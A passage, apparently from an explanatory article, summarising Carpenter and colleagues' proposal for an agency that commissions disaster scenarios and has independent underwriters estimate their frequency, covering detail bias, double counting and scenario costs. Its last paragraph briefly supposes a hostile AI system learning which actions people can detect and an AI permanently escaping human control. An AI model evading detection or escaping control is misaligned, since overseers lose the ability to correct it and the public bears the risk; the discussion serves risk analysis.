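Carpenter and colleagues also consider a scenario that could frighten a government into banning or delaying a technology. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, an analyst who ignores the scenario may make a better decision. If the underwriters are more sceptical, they can give the scenario a very low frequency and prevent an overreaction. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want to keep the two groups independent.

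The underwriters' independence should help, but they still have to read the scenario, and its details may raise their estimates. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the story about Poland, but those who read it gave the more detailed sequence a higher probability. Details also make the frequency harder to define. Knowing the street corner helps an insurer estimate the damage, but the chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at 11 on a particular morning is almost zero. Underwriters therefore have to decide which other bombings the story represents, and they may count some twice if another scenario also covers them. The agency could check for both problems by giving some underwriters only a one-line description of the disaster and comparing their estimates with the others'.

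The process also costs money, so Carpenter and colleagues say the agency should commission another scenario only if the expected benefit is at least the cost of writing and pricing it. The benefit includes better estimates and any new ways to prevent the disaster. They therefore favour scenarios that identify a point where somebody could have changed the outcome. In the Atlanta scenario, a writer might add how the bomber got the caesium, which would suggest places to guard.

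They acknowledge that their model treats disasters as independent, though one successful attack may encourage others. They also acknowledge that some disasters will remain unimagined, and that published scenarios could teach attackers what to try or show a hostile AI system which actions people are prepared to detect, so the agency might have to keep some of them secret. To estimate how often severe solar storms occur, the underwriters could start from more than a century of observations, but they would have no comparable record for an AI system that permanently escaped human control.
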